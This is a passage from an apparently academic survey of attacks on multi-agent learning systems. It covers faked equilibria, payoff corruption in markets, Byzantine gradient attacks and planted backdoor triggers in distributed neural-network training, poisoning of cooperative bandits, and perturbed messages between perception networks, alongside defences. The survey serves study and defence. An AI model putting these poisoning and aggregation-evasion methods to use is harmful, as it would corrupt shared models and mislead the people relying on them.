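The paper also tests a version of matching pennies with random rewards and 100 records per combination of actions. Faking a unique equilibrium required changing the recorded rewards by a total of 99 points on average, compared with 198 for the earlier method of making the target actions dominant. This probably overstates the benefit of the weaker goal, because raising the row player's reward for Heads against Tails by 1 is enough, on average, to achieve either goal. The earlier method's total seems to be twice as large because it treats the two players' rewards as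 separate entries and counts the changes to both.

An attacker cannot reliably fake a mixed equilibrium. The probabilities in such an equilibrium depend on the exact payoffs, so two games that differ only slightly usually have different equilibria. If the victims consider even a small range of games plausible, no single mixture can be the unique equilibrium of every game in that range.

### Possible defences

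Most work on defences deals with single learners. In 2022, Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for recorded data from several players and suggested robust statistics as a starting point. Liu and Lai left defences against attacks during play to future work.

The prisoner's dilemma dataset shows why robust statistics may help less than expected. An attacker can lower the average reward of a lone defector from 5 to 2 by changing three of the ten records from 5 to −5, a total change of 30 points. If the learner uses the median instead, the attacker has to alter at least five records, but changing six from 5 to 2 lowers the median to 2 with a total change of only 18 points. The median therefore protects against an attacker who can reach few records, but it makes the attack easier for one who can reach many and wants to keep the total change small.

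A learner that has the rules of its game can better detect false data by checking the data against them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it could reject a record in which Rock beats Paper. A learner trained on old records can also test a few actions in real play, where one round of Paper against Rock would expose the false record. This test is unreliable when the attacker can alter live rewards and so falsify the result.

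## How an attack on one agent changes the others

In most of the attacks on live learners described so far, the outsider alters the payoffs of every player whose behaviour it wants to change. But Yao and colleagues prove that altering one player's payoffs can be enough to change how the whole group behaves.

### A market with one resting point

The result concerns strongly monotone games. One example is a Cournot market in which three firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 10 minus 0.05 times their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make.

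A firm's slope is the amount its profit would change per extra unit of its own output. In this market it equals

9 − 0.05 × (total output + the firm's own output).

Compare any two output plans, and let d be the change in a firm's output between them. If we multiply each firm's d by the change in its slope and add up the results, we get

−0.05 × [(sum of the squared d's) + (sum of the d's)²],

which is never above −0.05 times the sum of the squared d's. A game is strongly monotone if this total is always at most −β times the squared distance between the two plans, for some β > 0. Roughly speaking, when the players move away from equilibrium, their own payoffs pull them back. At the market's single equilibrium, each firm produces 45 units and earns 101.25. Several learning rules approach this equilibrium even with bandit feedback.

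### Moving one firm's best response

The attacker picks a victim and a shift δ. Each round, it replaces the victim's profit with the profit the victim would have made by producing δ more units, plus an offset that depends only on the rivals' output. This lowers the output at which the victim's reported profit peaks, so its best response falls by δ whatever the rivals do.

The offset equals the victim's true profit at δ units below its best response, minus its true profit at the best response. It makes the false and true profits equal at exactly the output the attacker wants, which keeps the attacker's changes to the victim's profits small.

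Yao and colleagues' formulas make it easy to calculate a three-firm case, which their paper does not report. In this example, δ = 10 and both rivals produce 45.

| Victim's output | True profit | Reported profit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81.25 | 91.25 | +10 |
| 35 | 96.25 | 96.25 | 0 |
| 45 | 101.25 | 91.25 | −10 |

The reported profit peaks at 35, where the attacker changes nothing. In this market, the attacker always changes the reported profit by one point for each unit by which the victim misses its false best response. This affects the victim's choices in the same way as raising its unit cost from 1 to 2, but a refund cancels the extra cost once the victim behaves as intended.

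The rivals now face a smaller competitor and a higher price, so they produce more. This lowers the price, and the victim cuts its output further.

| | Before the attack | Only the victim has adjusted | New equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's output | 45 | 35 | 30 |
| Each rival's output | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Price | 3.25 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| Victim's true profit | 101.25 | 96.25 | 75 |
| Each rival's profit | 101.25 | 123.75 | 125 |

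The victim loses 26.25 points per round, 5 from its own mistake and 21.25 from the rivals' response to it. A study of the victim alone would therefore miss most of the damage. The rivals gain more than the victim loses because buyers pay a higher price.

No firm has a reason to leave the new outcome, because the rivals are best responding to their true payoffs and the victim to its false ones. The altered game is still strongly monotone, so a learning rule that would have led the firms to the old equilibrium leads them to this one instead.

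In other games the shift has to stay below β/L, where L measures how much the curvature of the victim's payoff varies with the players' actions. In the Cournot market the curvature is constant, so L is zero and any shift preserves strong monotonicity. In a Tullock contest, where each player's chance of winning a prize depends on their share of the total effort, the theorem's limit on the shift gets smaller as the number of players grows.

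The attacker has to know the victim's payoff function, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It also has to see what the other players did in each round, because the offset depends on their actions. It does not need to know the other players' payoffs or anyone's learning rule, but without those payoffs it cannot predict exactly where the group will settle. An attacker who can alter every player's payoffs can move the group in any direction.

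### How large the budget has to be

The attacker pays while the players are still moving towards the new equilibrium, so fast learners are cheaper to attack. Suppose the players' distance from equilibrium typically shrinks like t^(−α) after t rounds. Yao and colleagues measure this distance by its mean square and prove that the expected budget is at most of order

T^(1 − 2α/3).

With bandit feedback the fastest possible rate is α = 1/4, which gives T^(5/6).

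Yao and colleagues also prove that MD-SCB, a rule by Ba and colleagues that achieves the fastest rate, still converges to the true equilibrium if the total changes to payoffs grow more slowly than T^(3/4). This holds whichever players the attacker chooses and however it alters their payoffs. Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, T^(3/4) is about a third of T^(5/6). Yao and colleagues leave open what happens between T^(3/4) and T^(5/6).

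A simpler calculation seems to settle this in the attacker's favour. In the three-firm market, each round's change is at most about 1.22 times the distance between the firms' outputs and the new equilibrium. If the average distance shrinks like t^(−1/4), the changes add up to order T^(3/4). The published proof gives a larger exponent because it treats unlikely outcomes separately and assumes the maximum possible change for each of them. It also bounds the changes by a multiple of the distance in the other games it covers, so the smaller exponent should apply there too. If so, the attack becomes feasible at about the level of total change where MD-SCB's guarantee ends.

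### Slower learning as a defence

Users can make MD-SCB more robust by changing its learning rate. Each firm makes small random changes to its output, uses the resulting profits to estimate the slope of its profit function, and takes a step whose size is proportional to t^(−φ). Convergence is fastest at φ = 1/2, and a larger φ slows it by making later steps smaller.

A larger φ also makes the firm less sensitive to false profits. To estimate a slope, the firm divides by the size of its random change, so an error in the reported profit matters more when the change is small. The random changes shrink roughly like t^(−(1−φ)/2) over t rounds. After 10,000 rounds at φ = 0.5, they have fallen to a tenth of their initial scale, which multiplies the effect of an error by ten. At φ = 0.9, the effect is multiplied by only about 1.6.

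If the designer knows that the changes will total at most order T^ρ, where ρ is at least 1/4, the best setting in the theorem is φ = (2/3)(ρ + 1/2). The last column leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the guarantee weakens.

| Total changes | Best φ | Mean squared distance from the true equilibrium | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(1/4) | 0.50 | T^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| T^(1/2) | 0.67 | T^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
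| T^(3/4) | 0.83 | T^(−1/6) | 0.1 |
| T^(0.9) | 0.93 | T^(−1/15) | 0.4 |

The learners can therefore withstand any attack budget that grows as T^ρ with ρ below 1, but convergence soon becomes impractically slow as ρ rises. At ρ = 0.9, they would need about 30,000 times as many rounds to halve the squared distance. If the designer underestimates the attacker, the learners converge more slowly than planned, but they still reach the true equilibrium as long as the attacker's total changes grow more slowly than T^((1 + φ)/2). With φ = 0.67, the best setting for a budget of T^(1/2), that limit is about T^(5/6). Overestimating the attacker slows convergence unnecessarily.

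Yao and colleagues also analyse MAMD, an older and slower rule by Bravo and colleagues, and find no such trade-off. In their bounds, MAMD's fastest setting also tolerates the most corruption, up to about T^(2/3).

An attacker who only wants to delay the learners can attack early and then stop. At the fastest rate, a budget slightly above order T^(5/12) is enough to make the players' cumulative squared error grow faster than it would without an attack. Over a million rounds, that budget is a few hundred points, ignoring constant factors.

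Some other learning rules have guarantees against disturbances that stay small. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) proves that players who use certain optimistic learning rules converge to an equilibrium if their total departure from those rules stays finite. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) gives a method for two players whose bounds worsen only with the square root of the opponent's deviation. The same holds for altered payoffs, provided regret is measured on the altered payoffs. Neither result conflicts with the attack on one firm, because that attack's budget keeps growing with T.

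### Ten, fifty and a hundred firms

Yao and colleagues simulated the attack in markets of 10, 50 and 100 firms with the same demand and costs as above, running each case 20 times. All the firms used MD-SCB and could produce between 0 and 50 units, and the attacker shifted one firm's best response by 10. In every market the firms stopped approaching the original equilibrium. The attacker had to make larger changes when learning rates were slower, as the theorem predicts.

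With ten firms and the slowest learning rate, the changes appear to total roughly 400,000 points over about 17,500 rounds, or more than 20 per round. A firm's equilibrium profit in that market is only about 13 per round.

The attack moved the larger markets less. Yao and colleagues say that this agrees with their theorem, but the theorem only guarantees a move of at least order 1/n with n firms. The larger markets may instead have moved less because the victim's output reached zero in the simulations and could fall no further. If output could be negative, an exact calculation shows that the victim's output would fall by 20n/(n + 1) units and each rival's would rise by 20/(n + 1), so the total distance moved would grow slightly with n.

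| Firms | Output per firm before | Victim's new output if it could be negative | Distance moved in that case | Distance moved with outputs of at least zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.4 | −1.8 | 19.0 | 17.1 |
| 50 | 3.5 | −16.1 | 19.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.8 | −18.0 | 19.9 | 1.8 |

The effect shrinks because a firm in a large market has little output to lose. The victim can also never reach the point where the true and false profits agree, so with 100 firms the attacker would have to change the victim's profit by about 9 points in every round of the game. A shift of 0.9 would have driven the same firm out of the market, and the attacker could then have stopped changing its profit.

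This explanation depends on the direction of the shift. An appendix to the paper gives the shift as −10, which makes the victim produce more. The victim's output would then stay well above zero and the equilibrium would move by 19 to 20 units in all three markets, yet the appendix reports a smaller effect in larger markets. It also reports lower social welfare in the ten-firm market. If welfare means the firms' combined profit, this fits a shift of −10, which would lower profit from about 134 to 120, whereas a shift of +10 would raise it to 146. The zero limit therefore explains the experiment as the main text describes it, but the simulated firms may have moved less for another reason, such as not having settled by the end of the run.

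### A competitor who distorts one rival's learning

A firm inside the market can produce similar effects without tampering with anyone's profits. In the attack described in the first section, the attacker copies the small test changes that a victim makes to its own action. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) applies this attack to two firms that set prices. Both firms have a cost of 30 per unit, and together they sell 100 units. Firm 2 sells 5 units for every point by which its price is below firm 1's, and firm 1 sells the rest.

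When firm 1 tests a price one point higher, it should lose 5 sales. If firm 2 secretly raises its own price by half a point at the same time, firm 1 loses only 2.5. Firm 1 concludes that its customers care less about price than they do, and it charges more. Firm 2 adjusts the fraction of firm 1's price change that it copies until its own profit reaches a chosen target. The figures below follow from the paper's formulas, and the last row corresponds to its simulation, in which the target was 1,000.

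| Fraction copied | Victim's price | Deceiver's price | Victim's profit | Deceiver's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.79 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |

Moderate deception raises both firms' profits at the buyers' expense. The victim overprices, but this lets the deceiver raise its own price, which brings customers back to the victim. The victim earns less than under honest play only when the deceiver earns more than four times its own honest profit.

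*Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extends the method to any number of firms. The deceiver must know how often the victim makes test changes to its price and how large they are. In the paper's three-firm example, firm 1 deceives only firm 3, which raises its price significantly. By the paper's demand formula, each point that firm 3 adds to its price makes it worthwhile for firm 2 to add about 0.23 to its own and for firm 1 to add about 0.16. Firm 2 therefore profits from the deception without taking part in it.

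The two markets show why the effect on bystanders depends on the game. When firms choose quantities and the victim produces less, its rivals naturally produce more, which adds to the victim's loss. When firms choose prices and the victim mistakenly raises its own, its rivals raise theirs too, which reduces the loss from the mistake.

### One attacker against two learners

An attacker that stays within the rules of the game can reach its Stackelberg value against a single no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that this guarantee fails when there are two learners. After the attacker commits to a strategy, the learners still play a game with each other, and that game may have several equilibria.

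In both of his examples, one learner chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. Both learners get 1 point if they choose Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and nothing otherwise. The attacker has only one action, so it just collects its payoff.

| Learners' actions | Each learner's payoff | Attacker's payoff, game 1 | Attacker's payoff, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
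| Top, Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom, Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In game 1, the attacker's Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners choose the equilibrium that is best for the attacker. But if they start with Top and Left, they have no regret and no reason to change, so the attacker gets 0 forever.

Assuming the worst Nash equilibrium instead of the best does not repair the guarantee. In game 2, every Nash equilibrium gives the attacker 0, including the one in which both learners toss a coin. D'Andrea constructs two learning rules that repeat a cycle of three rounds:

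1. Top, Left
2. Bottom, Right
3. Bottom, Left

The attacker gets 0, 0 and −1, an average of −1/3. The row learner scores 1 in the two rounds when it plays Bottom, and would have scored the same with Top. In the remaining round it plays Top and cannot do better. The same reasoning applies to the column learner, so neither has any swap regret. The cycle is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the learners' moves are not independent.

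D'Andrea therefore replaces the old benchmark with the correlated Stackelberg value, which is the most the attacker can secure by committing to one mixed strategy if the learners answer with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the attacker. This value is 0 in game 1 and −1/3 in game 2. In game 2, a correlated equilibrium cannot make the unwanted outcome, Bottom and Left, more likely than either of the outcomes in which the learners score, because one of the learners would then gain by disobeying its recommendation. The unwanted outcome can therefore have a probability of at most 1/3.

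He proves that if every learner has low swap regret, the attacker can get as close as it likes to this value per round by repeating its committed strategy. The learners are then playing a fixed game among themselves, and learners with low swap regret approach its correlated equilibria. If they have only low ordinary regret, the set of possible responses grows to the coarse correlated equilibria, and the value the attacker can secure may be lower.

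These are worst-case guarantees. The cycle in game 2 arises because D'Andrea chose the learners' actions wherever their regrets did not determine them, and ordinary learners would be unlikely to fall into it. The theorem also does not limit what the attacker can win.

A small extension of game 1, in which the attacker has a second action called Push, shows how much more the attacker might get. Push gives the attacker nothing, but it gives the row learner 1 for Bottom and the column learner 1 for Right, whatever the other learner does. An attacker who commits to a fixed mixture has to play Push more than half the time to rule out Top and Left, so its correlated Stackelberg value is 1/2. If both learners use fictitious play, the attacker only needs to play Push once, in the first round. The row learner then moves to Bottom and the column learner to Right. Each learner's choice makes the other's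 correct, so they stay there and the attacker gets 1 point in every later round.

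## Attacks on learners that share messages, gradients or models

In the markets of the previous section, an attack on one firm reached its rivals only through prices and sales. An attacker can affect learners that pool gradients, observations or messages more directly, because one member's false report enters the calculations that guide the others. Several of the victims in this section are neural networks, but most of the attacks exploit how a group combines its reports.

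### One false gradient

In distributed learning, a central server holds a model's parameters and sends the current values to several workers each round. Each worker uses its own data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and sends the estimate back. The server averages the estimates and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose a server updates a one-parameter model by averaging reports from five workers. Four honest workers report 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, which average 1. The fifth wants the server to use −3, which would move the parameter the wrong way, so it reports −19. The five reports then add up to −15 and average −3. A worker that knows the other reports can produce any average u by reporting n × u minus the sum of the other reports, where n is the number of workers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard,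 El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a worker can also produce any value of a weighted sum that gives each report a non-zero weight. The paper calls workers that may report anything "Byzantine", a term from a 1982 paper on distributed computing by Lamport and colleagues.

The server could instead pick the single report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This stops one attacker but not two. If three honest workers report 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker can report −15 and the other −3. The −15 moves the average of all five reports to −3, and a report at the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks −3.

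Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, ignores distant reports when it scores each report. If up to f of the n workers may send false reports, Krum scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the report with the lowest score. In the first example, f is 1 and each report is scored against two neighbours.

| Report | Two nearest reports | Score |
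|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.41 |
| −19 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 784.10 |

Krum chooses 0.9. Its guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of workers and f the number of false ones, so it tolerates one false worker out of 5, or 24 out of 51. There are then too few other false reports to fill a false report's list of neighbours, so it can get a low score only by being close to some honest reports.

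The guarantee also requires the noise in each honest report to be small relative to the gradient. For five workers, one of them an attacker, Blanchard and colleagues' formula sets the limit at about 24% of the gradient's length. As the parameters approach an optimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero, so the guarantee stops applying unless the workers reduce the noise by averaging over more data.

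### Small lies that look like noise

Krum limits how far a false report can be from the honest ones and still be chosen, but the attacker can still choose the direction of the error. If the attacker in the example reports 0.7, copying the lowest honest report, the two copies each score 0.04 and Krum chooses 0.7. An attacker can bias the result in the same direction every round, whereas honest errors tend to cancel out over many rounds.

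*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. For each parameter, the corrupted workers use their own data to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest reports, so they do not need to see what the honest workers send. They then all report μ + zσ for some small z.

Suppose the server uses the median, and 24 of 50 workers are corrupted and report μ + zσ. If at least two honest workers report something higher, at least 26 of the 50 reports are no lower than the attacker's value, so the median cannot be lower either. Baruch and colleagues calculate that z can be as high as 1.75, but their formula counts all 50 workers as possible sources of the higher reports. Counting only the 26 honest workers gives about 1.4.

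The same reports also defeat Krum when a model has many parameters. Every honest report differs from the mean on thousands of parameters, so at z = 1 a false report is about as far from each honest report as the honest reports are from one another. But the false reports are identical, so the distance between them is zero and they get the lowest scores.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a neural network that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. About a fifth of the 51 workers were corrupted, and z was 1. Without an attack, the network classified 59.6% of test images correctly. The accuracies below are calculated from the percentage drops in the paper.

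| How the server combines reports | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean (for each parameter, averages the values nearest the median) | about 33% |
| Bulyan (selects reports with Krum, then applies a trimmed mean) | about 29% |
| Krum | about 20% |

The plain average did best because the honest workers diluted the attack, so it shifted the average by only 0.2σ. But a server that went back to plain averaging would again be vulnerable to a single report of −19, and an attacker with several workers can have one of them send it.

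The corrupted workers can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a certain mark. In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, the mark was a bright square in the corner. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted and z = 0.2, networks trained with the three robust rules gave 81% to 95% of marked photographs the attacker's label. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to between 52% and 56%, which might not alarm someone who did not know what accuracy to expect.

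### What robust aggregation can guarantee

Small lies can pass as noise, so theorists have recently studied how much damage they can do. An aggregation rule has robustness coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest workers' reports is never more than κ times the variance of those reports.

No rule can have a coefficient κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose four workers report 0 and one reports 5. If the 5 is false, the honest reports agree perfectly, so a robust rule must output 0. But one of the zeros could be the false report instead. The honest average would then be 1.25, and the rule's output of 0 would be off by 1.25. The squared error is 1.56 and the honest variance is 4.69, so κ must be at least their ratio, 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f) for five workers and one attacker.

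Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give tighter bounds for Krum and the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, an extension that averages several of the lowest-scoring reports. Practitioners already preferred MultiKrum because it performed better in experiments. For 50 workers of whom 10 may be false, their formulas give the following ranges. (Their version of Krum uses one more neighbour than the original.)

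| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – |
| Krum | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 40 reports | 1.3 | 4.4 |

The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so they do not prove that MultiKrum is safer, although its guarantee is better.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, work out what κ implies for training. Honest gradients differ partly because each worker uses a random sample of its data, and partly because the workers hold different data. Ruan and colleagues allow the average squared difference between an honest worker's true gradient and the group's to be as large as G² plus B² times the squared length of the group's gradient. They prove that the average squared gradient, which would be zero at an optimum, falls towards a floor of order

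κG² / (1 − κB²)

if each worker reports a running average of its recent gradients, a technique called local momentum. Without momentum, the floor has a second part of the same form, with the variance of the sampling noise in place of G². More rounds of training do not lower the floor, but a rule with half the coefficient at least halves it. The guarantee applies only if κB² is small enough, so workers with very different data need a more accurate rule.

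They also construct learning problems and aggregation rules for which these errors occur, so no proof based on κ alone can establish a lower error floor for these methods in general. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) gives lower bounds on the remaining error and on the number of gradients workers must compute.

Ruan and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. They trained two image classifiers with 17 workers, four of them false, under three attacks, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Momentum improved the results in every case, but the models still did not match one trained only on the honest workers' reports.

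### Bandit learners that share observations

Bandit learners can learn faster by sharing their rewards. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, study M agents that repeatedly choose among K actions, or "arms". In CO-UCB, the main algorithm they attack, each agent plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, calculated from all agents' rewards. The group therefore has to explore each arm once instead of once per agent, and its total regret grows like K log T instead of MK log T.

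When agents share observations, an attacker who can alter only one agent's rewards can mislead the whole group. Suppose 20 agents pool their observations, arm A gives a reward of 0.8, and arm B, the attacker's target, gives 0.3. All 20 agents try A in the same round. To make A look worse than B, the attacker changes one agent's reward from 0.8 to −13.2. The 20 rewards then add up to 2 instead of 16, which lowers A's pooled average to 0.1. All the agents use this average, so they all move to B. They then rarely try A again, so few unaltered rewards arrive to correct the average.

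Zuo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this attack makes all the agents choose the target in all but a sublinear number of rounds, while changing the rewards by a total of order K log T. The bound does not depend on the number of agents, but its constants can be large. With the settings from the paper's simulations, it allows about 23,000 tries of each non-target arm over 100,000 rounds. In other cooperative algorithms, one leader explores for the group, so the attacker only has to alter the leader's rewards.

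The attack relies on extreme reward values. If altered rewards had to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker in the example could lower A's pooled average only from 0.8 to 0.76, and the group would keep choosing A. A group that knows the possible range of its rewards could therefore resist a single corrupted member by discarding impossible values, and larger groups would be better protected.

### Agents with different options

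If some agents have access to fewer arms than others, the honest readings they share can undo the attack. Number the arms from best to worst, and suppose agent 1 can use arms 1, 2 and 3 while agent 2 can use only 1 and 2. The attacker wants agent 1 to choose arm 3, but agent 2 keeps playing arm 1 or 2 and shares an honest reading every time. The attacker has to corrupt these readings for as long as the agents play, so the total corruption needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

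Zuo and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who only wants to keep as many agents as possible away from their best arms. Even this can require a linear cost. Suppose agent 1 has arms 1 and 2, agent 2 has arms 2 and 3, and their best arms are 1 and 2 respectively. The attacker has to drive agent 1 to arm 2, but agent 2 then learns from agent 1's readings how good arm 2 is. Two agents conflict in this way if removing both agents' best arms would leave either of them with no arm.

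To choose which agents to mislead, the attacker groups them by their best arm and considers the groups from largest to smallest. It adds a group if doing so would leave every chosen agent with an arm that the attacker does not need to spoil.

Zuo and colleagues state that this method always finds at least 63% of the largest possible number of agents, but the guarantee appears to need further conditions. Suppose arm 1 is best for ten agents, each with a single alternative, and arms 2, 3 and 4 are each the alternative for some of them. Another 27 agents are split evenly between arms 2, 3 and 4 as their best arm, and all have arm 5 as their alternative. The method takes the group of ten first and can then add nobody, although the attacker could have misled the other 27 instead.

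The attacker can mislead a group of agents by altering the rewards of only some of them. For each arm it wants to spoil, it considers the agents for which that arm is best and picks the one with the worst alternative. This agent is the first to return to the spoiled arm, so the attacker can lower the arm's average again before unaltered rewards from the other agents restore it. The number of victims is at most the number of spoiled arms, and the total corruption is of order log T per spoiled arm, however many agents the attack affects.

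An attacker who doesn't know how the arms rank can first inflate readings to make the agents try every arm, and then attack. Zuo and colleagues simulated both versions with 20 agents, each with access to 5 of 20 arms. In both, the agents' average regret per round stayed high over 100,000 rounds, while the average amount by which the attacker changed the readings approached zero. When the paper appeared, nobody had proved a lower bound on how much such attacks must change the readings, so attacks that need smaller changes may exist.

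### Messages between neural networks

The attacks on gradients and bandits corrupt what a group learns, but an attacker can also wait until training is over and corrupt the messages that agents exchange while they work. In 2026, Standen and colleagues still described such attacks as a nascent research topic. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies the only system without reinforcement learning in the survey discussed in the first section.

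The agents detect objects together. Each agent uses a neural network to turn its camera or laser readings into a feature map, an array of numbers that describes the scene, and sends this map to the others. The receiver combines all the maps and draws a box around each object. One task uses images of objects on a table from several viewpoints. The other uses simulated laser scans from nearby self-driving vehicles, based on recordings of real traffic.

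The attacker changes each number in its own map by at most 0.1. In the strongest version, the attacker knows the receiver's network and calculates which changes will hide real objects, create false ones and misplace boxes. Random changes of the same size have no effect. Tu and colleagues measure accuracy by average precision, which is 100 for a perfect detector and counts a box as correct only if it closely overlaps the real object.

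On the table-top task with two agents, one of which is the attacker, average precision falls from 66 to below 1. The results for vehicles depend on how many vehicles there are and how the receiver combines their maps.

| Vehicles, including one attacker | No attack | Attack, receiver uses means | Attack, receiver uses medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
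| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

Medians lower the receiver's precision by two to three points when there are four or six vehicles and no attack. More attackers do more damage, especially if they coordinate. With two attackers among four vehicles, precision falls to 39.0 if they plan their changes separately and 28.3 if they plan them together.

An attacker who cannot see the receiver's network can train a substitute, design a disturbance against it, and hope that the disturbance also works on the receiver. With two vehicles, this lowers precision only from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks that perform the same task can arrange the numbers in their feature maps differently, even if they have the same design and training data, so a change that hides a car in one network's feature maps may have no effect in another's.

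Tu and colleagues improve the attack by having the attacker intercept real messages and train its network to produce maps that a third network cannot distinguish from the real ones. Precision then falls to 72.5 for the vehicles and from 66.3 to 42.6 on the table-top task. An attacker with full knowledge can still do much more damage.

The best defence in these experiments is adversarial training, in which the designers attack the system during training and reward it for correct detections. The table gives precision for four vehicles under coordinated attacks.

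| Attackers during training | No attack | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 |

Training against two attackers recovers nearly all the lost precision, and it lowers precision by only 0.2 points when nobody attacks. But the designers trained and tested the system against the same kind of attack, so the results do not show how well it would withstand disturbances that are larger or have a different aim.

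### One attack on several separate models

Learners that share nothing with one another can still face the same attack. A spammer, for example, sends one message to many organisations, each with its own filter. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models this as a game in which several learners each choose a linear regression model. As in the security games, the learners commit first and the attacker best responds. The attacker sees the models and makes a single change to the inputs they will all receive. It tries to bring every prediction close to its own target, but is penalised more for larger changes.

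Suppose all the learners predict that an output equals its input. The true input is 2 and the attacker's target is 10. The attacker adds up the squared distances between the learners' predictions and 10, adds 4 times the squared change in the input, and minimizes the total. It raises the input to 3.6 against one learner, 6 against four, and 8.4 against sixteen. Each additional learner makes a larger change worthwhile, so all the learners' predictions get worse.

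Differences between the models reduce this effect. Suppose two inputs both equal 2, and either alone would give an accurate prediction. If two learners both use the first input, the attacker raises it to 4.67. If each learner uses a different input, the attacker raises each input to 3.6, as it would if it faced each learner alone.

Tong and colleagues derive a formula for the attacker's best change to the inputs, given any set of models. Each learner can therefore calculate how its own choice affects the attack, and the problem becomes a simultaneous game among the learners. This game is hard to solve exactly, so they replace each learner's loss with an upper bound. The first step in deriving the bound adds a penalty that grows with the fourth power of the length of the learner's weight vector. The penalty is also larger if the attacker's target is far from the truth or if the attacker loses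 little by changing the inputs.

The simplified game has a unique equilibrium, which standard convex optimisation can find. All the learners use the same model in this equilibrium, so their protection comes from that model's robustness rather than from variety among their models. In the experiments, the equilibrium models were significantly more robust than conventional regularised regression, which penalises large weights but does not model an attacker. The theory assumes that the learners know how often attacks occur and how much making changes reduces the attacker's payoff, but Tong and colleagues relax this assumption in the experiments.

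### Whether a larger group is safer

The effect of adding honest members depends on how the attack spreads between learners. When a group relies on a shared aggregate, the effect depends mainly on whether the size of each report is limited. If gradients can be any size, one worker can control their plain average, however large the group is. In the vehicle experiments, where the attack could change each number by at most 0.1, going from two vehicles to six reduced the loss of precision from 75 points to 17.

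Sharing observations extends the effect of an attack because the false average also stops the group from collecting the data that would correct it. Adding agents with the same arms does not prevent this, because they abandon the affected arm too. An agent with fewer other arms to choose from can help by continuing to play that arm and reporting honest results.

An attack on one model carries over to a separately trained model only to the extent that both respond to the same change. Tu and colleagues' networks had the same design and training data, but their internal messages were arranged differently enough to block most of the attack. Linear regression models trained on similar data usually have similar weights, so a change that misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

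## Attacks on learning bidders, sellers and traders

An online advertising campaign typically involves millions of auctions, each lasting a few milliseconds, so software has to do the bidding. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan point out in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) that the platform selling the advertising space often knows this software in detail and may have designed it. A seller with this knowledge can plan its prices around the buyer's learning rule without altering any data.

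### Free items followed by high prices

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to one buyer. The buyer's value, the most it would willingly pay for the item, changes at random between rounds. In the paper's main example, the value is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, averaging 1/2. The seller knows these odds but not the value in any particular round.

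A seller who charges a fixed price can average at most 1/4 per round. The item sells every time at a price of 1/4, half the time at 1/2 and a quarter of the time at 1, so each price earns 1/4 on average. This maximum is the monopoly revenue, and here it is also the seller's Stackelberg value.

Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the buyer can either bid 1, which always wins, or bid nothing. The seller gives the item away for the first 5,000 rounds and then charges 1. For each value, the buyer keeps a running total of what each bid would have earned at that value, and picks the bid with the higher total.

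| Buyer's value | Total for bidding 1 after 5,000 rounds | Change per round after that | Rounds before the total reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,250 | −3/4 | 1,667 |
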